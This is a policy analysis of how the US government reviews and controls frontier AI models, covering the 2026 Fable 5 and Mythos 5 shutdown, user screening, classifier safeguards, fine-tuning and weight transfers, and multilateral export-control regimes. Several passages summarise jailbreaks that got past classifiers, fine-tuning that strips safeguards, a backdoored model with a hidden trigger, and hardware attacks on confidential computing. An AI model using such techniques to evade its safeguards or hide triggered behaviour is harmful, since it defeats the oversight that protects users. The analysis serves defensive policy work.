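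Critics think the secrecy favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wants the text made public. Smaller laboratories have also complained, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE told The National that a few people would control a powerful technology without democratic accountability.

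Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out retaliation. The Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when it told federal agencies to stop using the company's products after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, while an appeals court upheld another. None of this proves that the June letter was retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, but published criteria would let others judge whether it was.

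Very little is public about Glasswing's foreign members. Semafor reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Enikos' Greek account of a Politico story, reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations when it released the model in September, and did not give it to the institute. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to test new models and protect American systems before partners abroad received the models.

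A sound reason to start with a short list of organizations is that banks and software makers can repair flaws nobody else knows about if they get the model a few weeks before attackers have anything similar. But hospitals in Lyon and Ohio run much of the same software, so an all-American list protects foreign systems only when an organization on it shares a fix.

The government does not seem to have published any rule on hosted access since then. The November remote access rule doesn't apply to an American developer that serves Chinese companies from a data centre in Virginia. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers their internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed in December to have an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by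 31 January 2027. Neither commitment requires them to screen foreign customers.

### What should set off a review

Reviewers can't check every model and every customer, so they need a rule for deciding what to review. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency is to designate "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their cyber skills. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the August framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. A source in another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, said the definition amounts to telling developers that they know a frontier model when they're making one.

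The government could disclose the kinds of capability it tests for but keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. For example, it could announce that it tests whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, without revealing which networks it uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes a different gap, that developers can decline to take part.

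The June case suggests that a better trigger than "state of the art" is whether the product can do things that widely available models can't. A licence requirement on Fable 5 accomplishes little if an attacker can get the same answer from Kimi. Reviewers should assess the product in the form the customer will get, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath but their users can get very different things out of them.

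Anthropic is drafting something similar with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to grade jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. It might score high on ease of use, since Anthropic says it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. On 12 June, these scores would have given a regulator a mixed result and probably a case for demanding a repair within days, but it's hard to see how they would have supported a worldwide shutdown.

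### Checking who the users are

Anthropic's shutdown shows how little a host may know about its users. An internet address shows roughly where a user is connecting from, unless the user disguises it, but it doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague. A payment card shows a billing country. If the customer is a company, the host may know only the company's name, not which employees are using the model. Many customers also build products on a model, and the users of those products may never deal with the host.

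Establishing nationality requires an identity document that states citizenship, which a driving licence usually doesn't. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to consider their own controls on users' nationality too.

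Checking every user's identity documents would lock out many legitimate users. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a host checked 200 million documents and wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would turn away 2 million legitimate users. A spy with a borrowed passport would still pass, as would an accomplice with a real one.

Matching the check to the model would be more sensible. For a model like Fable 5, a host could identify the paying customer, screen it against the government's lists and ask who owns it. The São Paulo drug company would answer a few questions once and then use the model like any other customer. For a model like Mythos 5, the host would approve each organisation, have it name its users, and give each user a separate login tied to a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone wouldn't be enough to log in.

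Lutnick's second letter already granted access by organisation. A French citizen employed by a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not. This is much easier to administer than screening individuals by nationality, because the bank has already checked its employees. It also makes the bank responsible for them, which is reasonable only if the terms of access state what the bank must do when an employee leaves or starts behaving oddly.

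### Safeguards, logs and withdrawal

Once a customer has access, the host still controls what the model will do for them. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who narrowly gets past them will usually get an answer to one of those harmless requests and not something dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique unlocked only requests of this harmless kind.

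To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. If exactly 1% of attempts still got through, independently each time, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance of a harmful answer may be lower, because Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. Still, a host can't rely on blocking alone. A hundred near-identical attempts from one account are easy to spot if someone keeps the records and reviews them.

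Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and admits that this loses it some goodwill. The drug company may not want its unpublished molecules on Anthropic's servers for a month. But a patient attacker could spread requests over half a year, and 30 days of records could miss the pattern. The provider could delete the content of ordinary exchanges after 30 days but keep a longer record of which accounts triggered the classifiers, and how often. The approval should specify these retention periods, who may read the logs, and whether the customer's own government can ask for them.

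The terms should also say how access ends. In June, Anthropic received no notice or written evidence, and could comply with the order only by closing both models to everyone. In an ordinary suspension, the host could first block the behaviour that caused concern, then suspend the accounts involved, and close access to a wider group only if that failed. A government that orders more than this should give the host its evidence, in confidence if necessary, and should have to renew the order after a week or two. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

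The Commerce Department would answer that speed matters more, and its spokesman pointed to how much it had settled in two weeks. Speed does matter more during an attack, but no one had shown Anthropic any harm from the technique in Amazon's report. A better classifier ended the dispute, and Anthropic could have trained it while at least some customers kept access to the model.

### Foreign staff inside the laboratory

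The June letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the company's two newest models, which some of them had quite possibly helped build. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted those employees from the restriction on Mythos 5.

Ordinary export law can have the same effect more slowly, through the deemed-export rule described earlier. The rule exempts US green card holders and recognised refugees, who count as US persons, and it treats a researcher who was born in China but became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. One who is still a Chinese citizen needs a licence before seeing technology controlled for China, and the decision would take 62 days at BIS's 2025 average. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, so the researcher could miss an entire generation of the model.

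BIS commonly requires a technology control plan as a condition of such a licence. The plan lists what is controlled and who may see it, and describes how the employer prevents anyone else from seeing it, through separate storage, staff training and regular audits. An AI laboratory could write one without barring people from the building, because very few employees need to copy the weights. Many more need to send questions to an unreleased model, and they can do that through a logged, internal version of the hosted access that customers use.

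Employers who take export checks on employees too far can violate US immigration law, which limits discrimination by citizenship. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims about how it had combined export checks with checks on new employees' right to work. Guessing someone's nationality from a name or birthplace would be even worse.

Nationality is relevant because a government can threaten its citizens' relatives at home, but it is a weak guide to who will steal. A laboratory that watches only its foreign staff will miss an American who needs money, while limits on copying weights protect against theft by either. The August framework seems to take this approach for models under government review. Axios reports that it restricts employees' access and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who used the model, without mentioning citizenship.

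### When an answer is itself controlled technology

Another way to apply export law to a hosted model is to look at its outputs rather than the model itself. An engineer in Texas who emails controlled missile data to a colleague in Brazil has exported technology. A chatbot that sends the same data to the same person would seem to have caused the same export, and export law has no exception for machine-written text. The Law Reform Institute's tests, described earlier, suggest that leading models already give such answers.

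This theory avoids the weakest part of Lutnick's letter because it identifies the controlled item. It would also justify far less restriction. Mayer Brown offers roughly this theory as the narrow reading of the letter, in which BIS was worried about what these models could produce and was not claiming power over AI models in general. On that reading, the drug company could use Fable 5 freely until it asked for something controlled for Brazil.

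It can be hard to tell which of a model's answers contain controlled technology. Only information that is specifically responsible for a controlled level of performance counts as "required" technology under the EAR. An account of how a gas centrifuge works wouldn't qualify, but the details that let one run at a controlled speed might. Public information is mostly exempt, and a developer could argue that this covers a model that only recombines public texts, but it doesn't cover a step that the model fills in and nobody has published. The developer and the user may both be unable to tell when this has happened.

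Whether an answer is controlled can also depend on why the user wants it. The Commerce Control List includes technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, but exempts information that people exchange to report or fix vulnerabilities. The same explanation of a flaw could be exempt when a Brazilian bank wants to fix it and controlled when a criminal wants to exploit it. Someone exporting a single document can spend weeks classifying it and can ask BIS for a ruling, but a host would have to classify millions of answers a day, each within seconds. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

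Hosts liable for every bad answer would refuse many harmless questions about chemistry, aircraft and computer security, much as Fable 5's classifiers already do. BIS could reduce these refusals with a licence exception for hosts that run an approved filter, test it regularly and report serious failures. A single bad answer from such a host would not be a violation, and officials would review the filter instead.

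### Protection and dependence abroad

The security case for restricting Mythos 5 is strong. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and a foreign intelligence service could use it against American hospitals and power companies. Even Mayer Brown accepts that the reported capabilities give Lutnick's fear a factual basis. The case for restricting Fable 5 is much weaker if Anthropic's comparison is right, because a military hacker in China who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7.

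The shutdown hurt American firms and friendly countries. Axios describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered when the models became unavailable, and Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending so heavily on decisions in Washington. President Macron expressed the same worry when he warned about an American off switch. The State Department told The National that it sees no contradiction between protecting critical technology and leading a coalition of AI partners, but a partner that can't find out whether it qualifies as "trusted" may disagree.

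Foreign users can switch to open Chinese models, which Washington can't cut off. The August framework explicitly exempts open models once their developers have released them, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, saying the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. A European company that downloads one of these models can keep running it whatever any government decides, but if it uses a version hosted in China, its access can be cut off from there. So far the evidence for a large shift to Chinese models is mostly complaints from officials, which don't show that customers are cancelling contracts. The outage was also short, at eighteen days.

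Screening would have fewer drawbacks if it treated allies differently from adversaries. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, thinks Washington was wrong to keep Mythos from its Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors welcomed her comments, though he understands why American companies and officials are careful with tools this powerful. Admitting the cyber agencies of close allies would be a fairly safe start, since they already handle American secrets. Private companies are harder to screen. The Glasswing partner that reportedly alarmed American officials was from South Korea, a US ally, so a list of friendly countries would have let it through. Officials would still need to check who owns the company, where it operates and which of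 its staff would use the model.

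## Reviewing fine-tuning help and transfers of weights

To get a model that works well on its own molecules, the São Paulo company could upload its laboratory results to the developer's fine-tuning service and use the tuned model there. It could also hire the developer's engineers to help train its own model, or ask for the weights and run them in Brazil. A sales contract might call any of these "customisation", but the company ends up with something very different in each case, so a reviewer should treat them as separate requests.

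### Tuning on the provider's servers

When the developer tunes the model on its own servers, the company gets better answers but doesn't receive the weights. The developer can delete the tuned model within minutes if something goes wrong, though the company keeps whatever answers it has saved. The main risk is that the extra training weakens the model's safeguards.

Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards with very little data. Russinovich and colleagues (2026) reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on a single prompt weakened the safeguards of 15 open-weight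 models.

Checking the training data catches some harmful fine-tuning. But Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, got harmful answers from a model after tuning it on data in which every example looked innocent. The data can also be too large to read in full. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, which would take one person about 25 working years to read, so a reviewer has to rely on automated filters and a sample.

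Even a small sample of the drug company's data would be hard to judge. The company has good reason to train on toxicity records, which help it discard poisonous compounds, but the same records would help someone else look for them. A reviewer can't tell from the data alone which use is intended, so it helps to know where the data came from, what job the tuned model will do and which staff will use it. The approval can then limit access to those staff and list for the provider the kinds of requests that would be unusual for that job.

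The provider should also test the tuned model with the same dangerous requests it used on the original. If the tuned model fails 1% of the time, a test with 100 requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and it takes about 300 requests to cut that chance to 5%. Even a long test can miss a failure that somebody has hidden. Betley's group built one model that misbehaved only when a question contained a particular trigger, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have passed it. So the provider needs to keep its filters and logs running on the tuned model and repeat the tests after every further round of tuning.

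### Lending engineers

Suppose the developer instead sends two engineers to São Paulo for six months. They know how to clean the data, which training settings tend to work, and how to recognise a failing run before it wastes a month of computing. Some of this is in published papers, but the rest is in internal code and the engineers' heads, and the company's staff will have learned a good part of it by the time the engineers leave. A government can't reverse that by forbidding later visits.

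The reviewer should care more about what the company wants to build than about its data. Helping a drug company measure whether its model predicts toxicity correctly adds little to anyone's ability to build frontier models, but helping it run a training job across thousands of chips adds a lot, and the staff who learn how can later take jobs elsewhere. A reviewer would want to know what model the company is training, on whose chips, who will get the finished weights, and whether any staff also work for a military institute.

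Nobody can monitor six months of conversation, so the approval has to describe the work narrowly. It could list the tasks, name the code that the engineers may leave behind, and rule out unpublished training methods. The engineers should also have someone to tell if the questions start to go beyond the approved work. For example, a chemist who keeps asking how to coordinate 10,000 chips is probably not asking for the sake of chemistry research.

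### Delivering the weights

If the company asks for the weights, the reviewer should find out why hosted access or hosted tuning won't meet its needs. The developer could run the model in its own data centre in Brazil if, for example, hospitals there won't let patient data leave the country. Sending the weights there is still an export, but the customer never holds them. If the company's laboratory network has no internet connection, the model has to be in the building, but the developer could still supply and seal the machines.

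A request is hard to decide when the customer wants the weights because it fears an American shutdown like the one in June 2026. Conditions such as a guaranteed year's notice can delay a cut-off, but either the customer has to accept the risk of one or the supplier's government has to give up the power to impose it.

For any delivery, the reviewer needs to know who owns the site, who has administrator rights, who repairs the machines, where the backups go, and what happens to the weights if somebody buys the company. The reviewer should also assume that the recipient will fine-tune the model, and ask for tests of the most dangerous version the recipient could plausibly make. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and then tested it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight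 LLMs*). Testing the model as released would have been much less informative, because refusals are the easiest thing for a recipient to remove.

Teaching a model dangerous knowledge it never had may be harder than undoing its training to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a model's original training data. The model then resisted further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and with about 7 billion parameters it was much smaller than a frontier model. The filter might also remove biology that a drug company needs. Still, a filtered model seems better to deliver than one that was only trained to refuse.

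### The control on closed weights

From January 2025 until November 2026, the Commerce Control List had one entry specifically for model weights, 4E091. According to GAO, exporters were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days before that date BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The National Law Review reports that GAO later concluded this announcement was itself a rule that should have gone to Congress. The entry's text shows how hard it is to define which weights should need a licence.

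The entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS used computing as a reasonable proxy for performance. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, which BIS also used in its worked example. At that rate, a model that uses 1 trillion parameters for every token reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total.

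BIS also anticipated distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a closed frontier model could therefore need a licence, however little compute its own training used.

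Published weights were exempt. Models derived from them were also exempt unless the developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. That allowance is generous, at about 4,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune a 1-trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens (author's calculation).

Another exclusion raised the threshold as open models improved. The entry didn't cover a closed model if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to match the most capable open model using the best published methods. This kept BIS from requiring licences for models roughly equivalent to ones anyone could download. But because the exclusion compared training operations rather than the models themselves, a developer with efficient secret methods could train a model better than any open one, stay below the threshold, and need no licence.

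*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is right that the control could do nothing about capable open models, which an applicant could download without asking anyone. But it is too harsh in arguing that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. An exemption for open models was hard to avoid, because requiring a licence for a public file would mostly inconvenience honest exporters.

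The foreign-product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad in facilities built around controlled American chips. This included fine-tuned or compressed versions, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Norway would have needed a US licence to send the weights to the São Paulo company. The application would have faced a presumption of denial because Brazil was not on the list of favoured partners.

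Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises an exception that let companies from the United States and its closest partners move closed weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. The companies had to meet storage and staffing standards. An American company could therefore have kept a controlled model in its own secure data centre in São Paulo and let the drug company use it from there. BIS placed no new restriction on access through an app or programming interface.

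BIS limited fine-tuning of controlled models at approved data centres to 25% of the original training operations. Such a limit can stop a customer from making a model much more capable, but not from removing its safeguards, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing.

The entry also affected companies that rent out computing. BIS warned them that if they helped a foreign customer train a controlled model, the customer might export the weights without a licence. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* describes this as indirectly restricting cloud services for Chinese AI developers, a restriction that ended when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. The remote access rule now covers many of the same services directly.

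### What remains after 4E091

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign-product rule for chips when it removed entry 4E091. The separate rule for weights no longer applies to anything, because it depended on that entry. Closed weights made in the United States are probably still subject to the EAR as unpublished software or technology, but no list entry covers them specifically.

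As a result, the rules are stricter for chips than for weights. A seller needs a licence to send the São Paulo company a single server of H100s, while the developer of a frontier model could seemingly send it the weights without one, provided nothing about the buyer raised suspicion. Developers rarely want to, since the weights are their most valuable property, but one that was short of money or seeking investment from a foreign government might.

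Three older controls still apply: the end-use rule for weapons programmes, the control on help from US persons, and the is-informed letter. The end-use rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because a buyer can say it wants help with chemistry, which gives the exporter no particular missile or pathogen to suspect.

For engineers, the control on US persons matters more because it applies whatever model they work on. BIS can also define prohibited support for all US persons at once. According to CSET, BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict Americans' help with making advanced chips in China, without having to show that any particular job would contribute to a weapon. In December 2022, Congress expanded the power to cover support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service".

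BIS could use that wider power to require a licence for helping a foreign intelligence service train an AI model, without setting a minimum size or capability for the model. CSET thought this would be useful where officials can't define a clear technical threshold. The power wouldn't help much with a commercial developer with no known link to such a service, and an American engineer can usually help such a developer without a licence.

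WilmerHale notes that the November rule also adds an is-informed power for specified items going to certain people or places. An is-informed letter about weights would probably have a stronger legal basis than the June 2026 letters about hosted models, because a specific file is exported at a specific time. The power is less useful when BIS doesn't know about the deal, since developers don't have to announce in advance that they are sending weights abroad, and a letter that arrives after the transfer is too late.

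A modest replacement for 4E091 would require developers to notify BIS, say 30 days before sending the weights of a closed frontier model to a foreign company. This would leave most decisions with the developer and give BIS time to send a letter when needed.

### Conditions on a delivered model

Developers already deliver some closed models to customers' premises. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In August 2025 Google made its closed Gemini models available on servers that run inside a customer's building with no internet connection, and named several Singaporean government agencies among the first customers. Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere sell models that customers run on their own machines.

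Encrypted storage is routine in such deployments, but it protects the weights only while they are stored, because the machine has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing deals with part of this problem by keeping the decrypted data inside a protected area of the processor, where even the machine's administrator can't read it. Before the developer releases the decryption key, the chip proves that it is genuine and is running the approved software. Recent Nvidia AI chips support confidential computing, and Google uses it in its Gemini servers.

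A customer that keeps the machine in its own building has time and privacy to attack it. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how academic researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. They could also undermine the check by which an Nvidia chip proves that it is running in protected mode. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but it would be easy for a foreign intelligence service, so hardware protections work better as a supplement to checking the customer than as a substitute.

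The AI Diffusion Rule set more conditions. The weights had to stay on machines that no other organisation used, in a data centre with no windows in the server area. The site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify its security every year. The operator couldn't give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country.

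Under AGORA's copy, the operator also had to set a maximum data output rate for every connection through which someone might reach the weights. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow interface, such as one for questions or fine-tuning, and had to secure it against extraction.

If outgoing traffic is capped at about 63 kilobytes a second, anyone smuggling out a 1-terabyte file of weights would need six months. A model that writes 100 tokens a second for one user sends perhaps 400 bytes a second, so about 160 simultaneous users would reach the cap. The drug company's research team would stay well below it. A national chatbot with a million users would need so much outgoing capacity that a cap alone would hardly slow a thief.

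| Condition | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Machine must decrypt the weights to run them | Routine |
| Hardware that runs but won't export the weights | Skilled attackers with physical access | In use, including in Gemini servers on customers' premises |
| Site run by the provider | Dishonest staff, or seizure by the host government | In use, mostly in the provider's own data centres |
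| Cap on outgoing data | Large services need high capacity | Anthropic uses one for its own weights; BIS never enforced its version |
| Government inspection | Can't find a copy held elsewhere | Established for chips, a proposal for delivered weights |
| Staged release | Customer can behave well until the last stage | In use for hosted models, a proposal for delivered weights |

A site run by the provider probably reduces the risk most, because the customer's staff never get administrator rights and the provider can still switch the model off. But the host government could seize the building, so the provider should hold the decryption keys in another country and require the machines to retrieve them again every few days. On a network with no internet connection, a technician would have to bring new keys in person.

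Under staged release, a customer would start with hosted access, move to a site run by the provider after a year without problems, and receive the weights only if it still needs them. A cautious developer might deliver last year's model while keeping the newest one on its own servers. This adds little security risk if open models are already as capable as the older one.

### What a refusal buys

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Using this scale, *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) found that open-weight models take about three months on average to match the best models. In January 2026, Epoch AI used the same scale to show that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The first figure is lower partly because it includes American open models,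 which the second excludes.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates individual Chinese models. The National Law Review reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which the article describes as about six months older. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the gap between their releases was closer to four months. Kimi K3 then beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, though coding results are weak evidence of a model's other skills.

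Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the models and the tests. These figures are averages over many skills, and a reviewer should look for the gap in the skill that makes a particular model dangerous. An open model that writes essays as well as a closed one may be a year behind at breaking into networks, or it may already be just as good.

Refusing a request can prevent much of the potential misuse even if it delays the applicant by only a few months. Suppose a new model can find software flaws that attackers could exploit for about a year, until defenders have fixed most of them. A refusal that keeps the applicant from getting a comparable model for eight months removes two-thirds of its opportunity for misuse, and one that does so for three months removes a quarter. Refusals can also keep providing this benefit, because by the time open models match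 this year's closed model, there is a better closed model to withhold. An applicant without another source stays several months behind for as long as the gap between open and closed models lasts.

However, the applicant may go to another supplier. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many models. The figure shows how easily developers switch, but it can't be taken as the Chinese share of AI use worldwide, because OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most. A company that downloads a Chinese model has no licence conditions to meet, no provider reading its logs and no one retesting the model after tuning. The American government loses the information an approved deal would have given it, and any chance to cut the company off.

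The second argument is strongest for ordinary businesses. The drug company can do most of its work with an open model from six months ago, so refusing it a comparable closed model costs an American developer a sale and prevents very little. An attacker who wants the newest hacking abilities can't get them from an old open model, so even a short delay matters for that applicant. As with hosted access, the relevant comparison is between the requested model and what the applicant could download that day, measured on the dangerous skill. 4E091 included a crude version of this comparison, but nothing on the current control list does.

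If a transfer of weights is refused, the developer can still offer to tune the model on its own servers. That gives the drug company most of what it wanted and less reason to look elsewhere. The company may still prefer to download Qwen and hire an American consultancy to tune it, in which case only the control on US persons could apply.

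## Sharing information with partner governments

A company that BIS refuses can take the same order to a distributor in Rotterdam or a data centre in Osaka, where officials may review it without knowing about the refusal. Suppose every country's check catches 80% of the applicants who intend diversion, as in the hypothetical check described earlier. Such an applicant has a 20% chance of getting through in one country. If it tries five countries and the checks fail independently, it has a 67% chance of getting through in at least one.

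As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that were not on any control list. But they had no forum for coordinating with other nuclear suppliers, and it took them several years to arrange controls on particular items. The standard remedy today is the denial notice, in which one government tells its partners that it has refused an export.

### How the four supplier regimes handle a refusal

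Four groups of supplier countries exchange denial notices. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear goods, the Australia Group with chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) with missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and most other dual-use technology, including computers and electronics.

The nuclear group began exchanging denial notices in 1992, after a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had used unlisted dual-use goods in a secret weapons programme. Its members agreed to consult any member that had refused a dual-use export before approving it themselves, according to the group's own history, which the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The United States runs the group's information-sharing system. Under a later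 amendment, which the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) reproduces, suppliers should show special restraint on sensitive nuclear exports to a country where companies face active denial notices from more than one government.

The missile and chemical-biological regimes have much the same rule, usually called "no undercut". The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) apply it to an "essentially identical" export, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and the same recipient. The rule stops applying once the original refusal expires or the issuing government withdraws it. Members also have to consider whether anyone has refused the buyer before and whether the buyer can store the item securely, which would be a good question to ask about a request for model weights too.

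The Wassenaar Arrangement has the most detailed procedure but requires the least of its members. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), governments report refusals of ordinary dual-use items in batches, twice a year. The suggested contents include the destination, the item, the quantity and the reason, but not the buyer's name. An official who reads that another country refused to export 2,000 processors to Malaysia can't tell which Malaysian company to look out for. For items on two shorter lists, Sensitive and Very Sensitive, members report each refusal separately and include the recipient, any agents and the stated use.

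| | What members report | Deadline | Can another member supply the buyer? | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Refusals of dual-use items | None in its public overview | Yes, after consulting | Each government decides |
| Australia Group | Refusals of listed items | None in its guidelines | Yes, after consulting | Each government decides |
| MTCR | Refusals of listed items | None in its public overview | Yes, after consulting | The governments consult bilaterally |
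| Wassenaar | Refusals to buyers in non-member countries | 60 days for sensitive items, otherwise twice a year | Yes, without consulting | Each government decides; others can ask questions through diplomatic channels |

A Wassenaar member that approves a sale another member refused in the past three years only has to tell the others afterwards, within 60 days, and only for sensitive items. By then the buyer may have the goods. Wassenaar notices also don't cover buyers in member countries, so a request from a front company in Mexico or Turkey wouldn't lead to one. The MTCR doesn't distinguish between buyers in member and non-member countries, and membership doesn't entitle a country to other members' technology.

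Sixty days is also very slow for rented compute. A customer with 2,000 H100s can use 2.88 million chip-hours in that time, slightly more than DeepSeek reported using for the final training run of V3. A notice about an AI request needs to arrive within a day or two.

### What the lists cover

Wassenaar's list controls powerful computers using a measure suited to older scientific work. The measure, adjusted peak performance, counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and the control starts at 70 trillion weighted operations a second. AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. By Nvidia's published speeds, a server with eight H100s scores between about 80 and 245, depending on how an official classifies the processors, which puts it above the threshold. A server with eight of the newer B300s is much faster for AI but scores about 9 at most, because Nvidia cut most of that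 chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic.

The other three lists contain very little about computing. The most relevant entry, on the Australia Group's list, covers software that lets certain DNA synthesisers design and build genetic elements from digital sequence data. It might cover a biological design model sold with such a machine, but it wouldn't cover a general chatbot. None of the four lists names model weights or treats computing time as an item.

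Governments can refuse exports of unlisted items under catch-all controls, which the nuclear and missile regimes and the Australia Group all call for. But the no-undercut rule generally doesn't apply to these refusals. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters that, after a U.S. refusal, partners have agreed to consult Washington about the same or similar items for the same end user, unless the refusal was made under catch-all controls. It adds that many countries take catch-all refusals into account anyway. The Nuclear Suppliers Group encourages but does not require its members to share them.

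This is a serious gap for AI. Since BIS removed entry 4E091, a refusal to let someone export model weights would normally rest on an end-use control or an is-informed letter. The American entry for AI chips, 3A090, isn't on Wassenaar's list either, so the Wassenaar procedures don't require BIS to tell anyone when it refuses a buyer a chip that falls only under that entry.

### Controls outside Wassenaar

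Adding AI chips to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list would require Russia's agreement, because Russia is a member and the Arrangement takes every decision by consensus. Western officials say Russia has blocked many additions since it invaded Ukraine, another member, in 2022. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't check which country blocked which item.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members were slow to reach consensus even before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2013 they added controls on intrusion software, and security researchers complained that the wording would restrict ordinary work on fixing security flaws. Members didn't agree on revised wording to protect that work until December 2017. An AI control with a similar mistake would be out of date before members corrected it.

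Some governments have therefore copied each other's controls instead. Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan adopted national controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making technology in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 BIS introduced similar controls and a licence exception for exports to countries with matching ones. The exception gives governments a commercial reason to adopt matching controls, and no single member can veto the arrangement. In 2025 the European Commission added such items, including some advanced computing circuits, to the EU's common control list.

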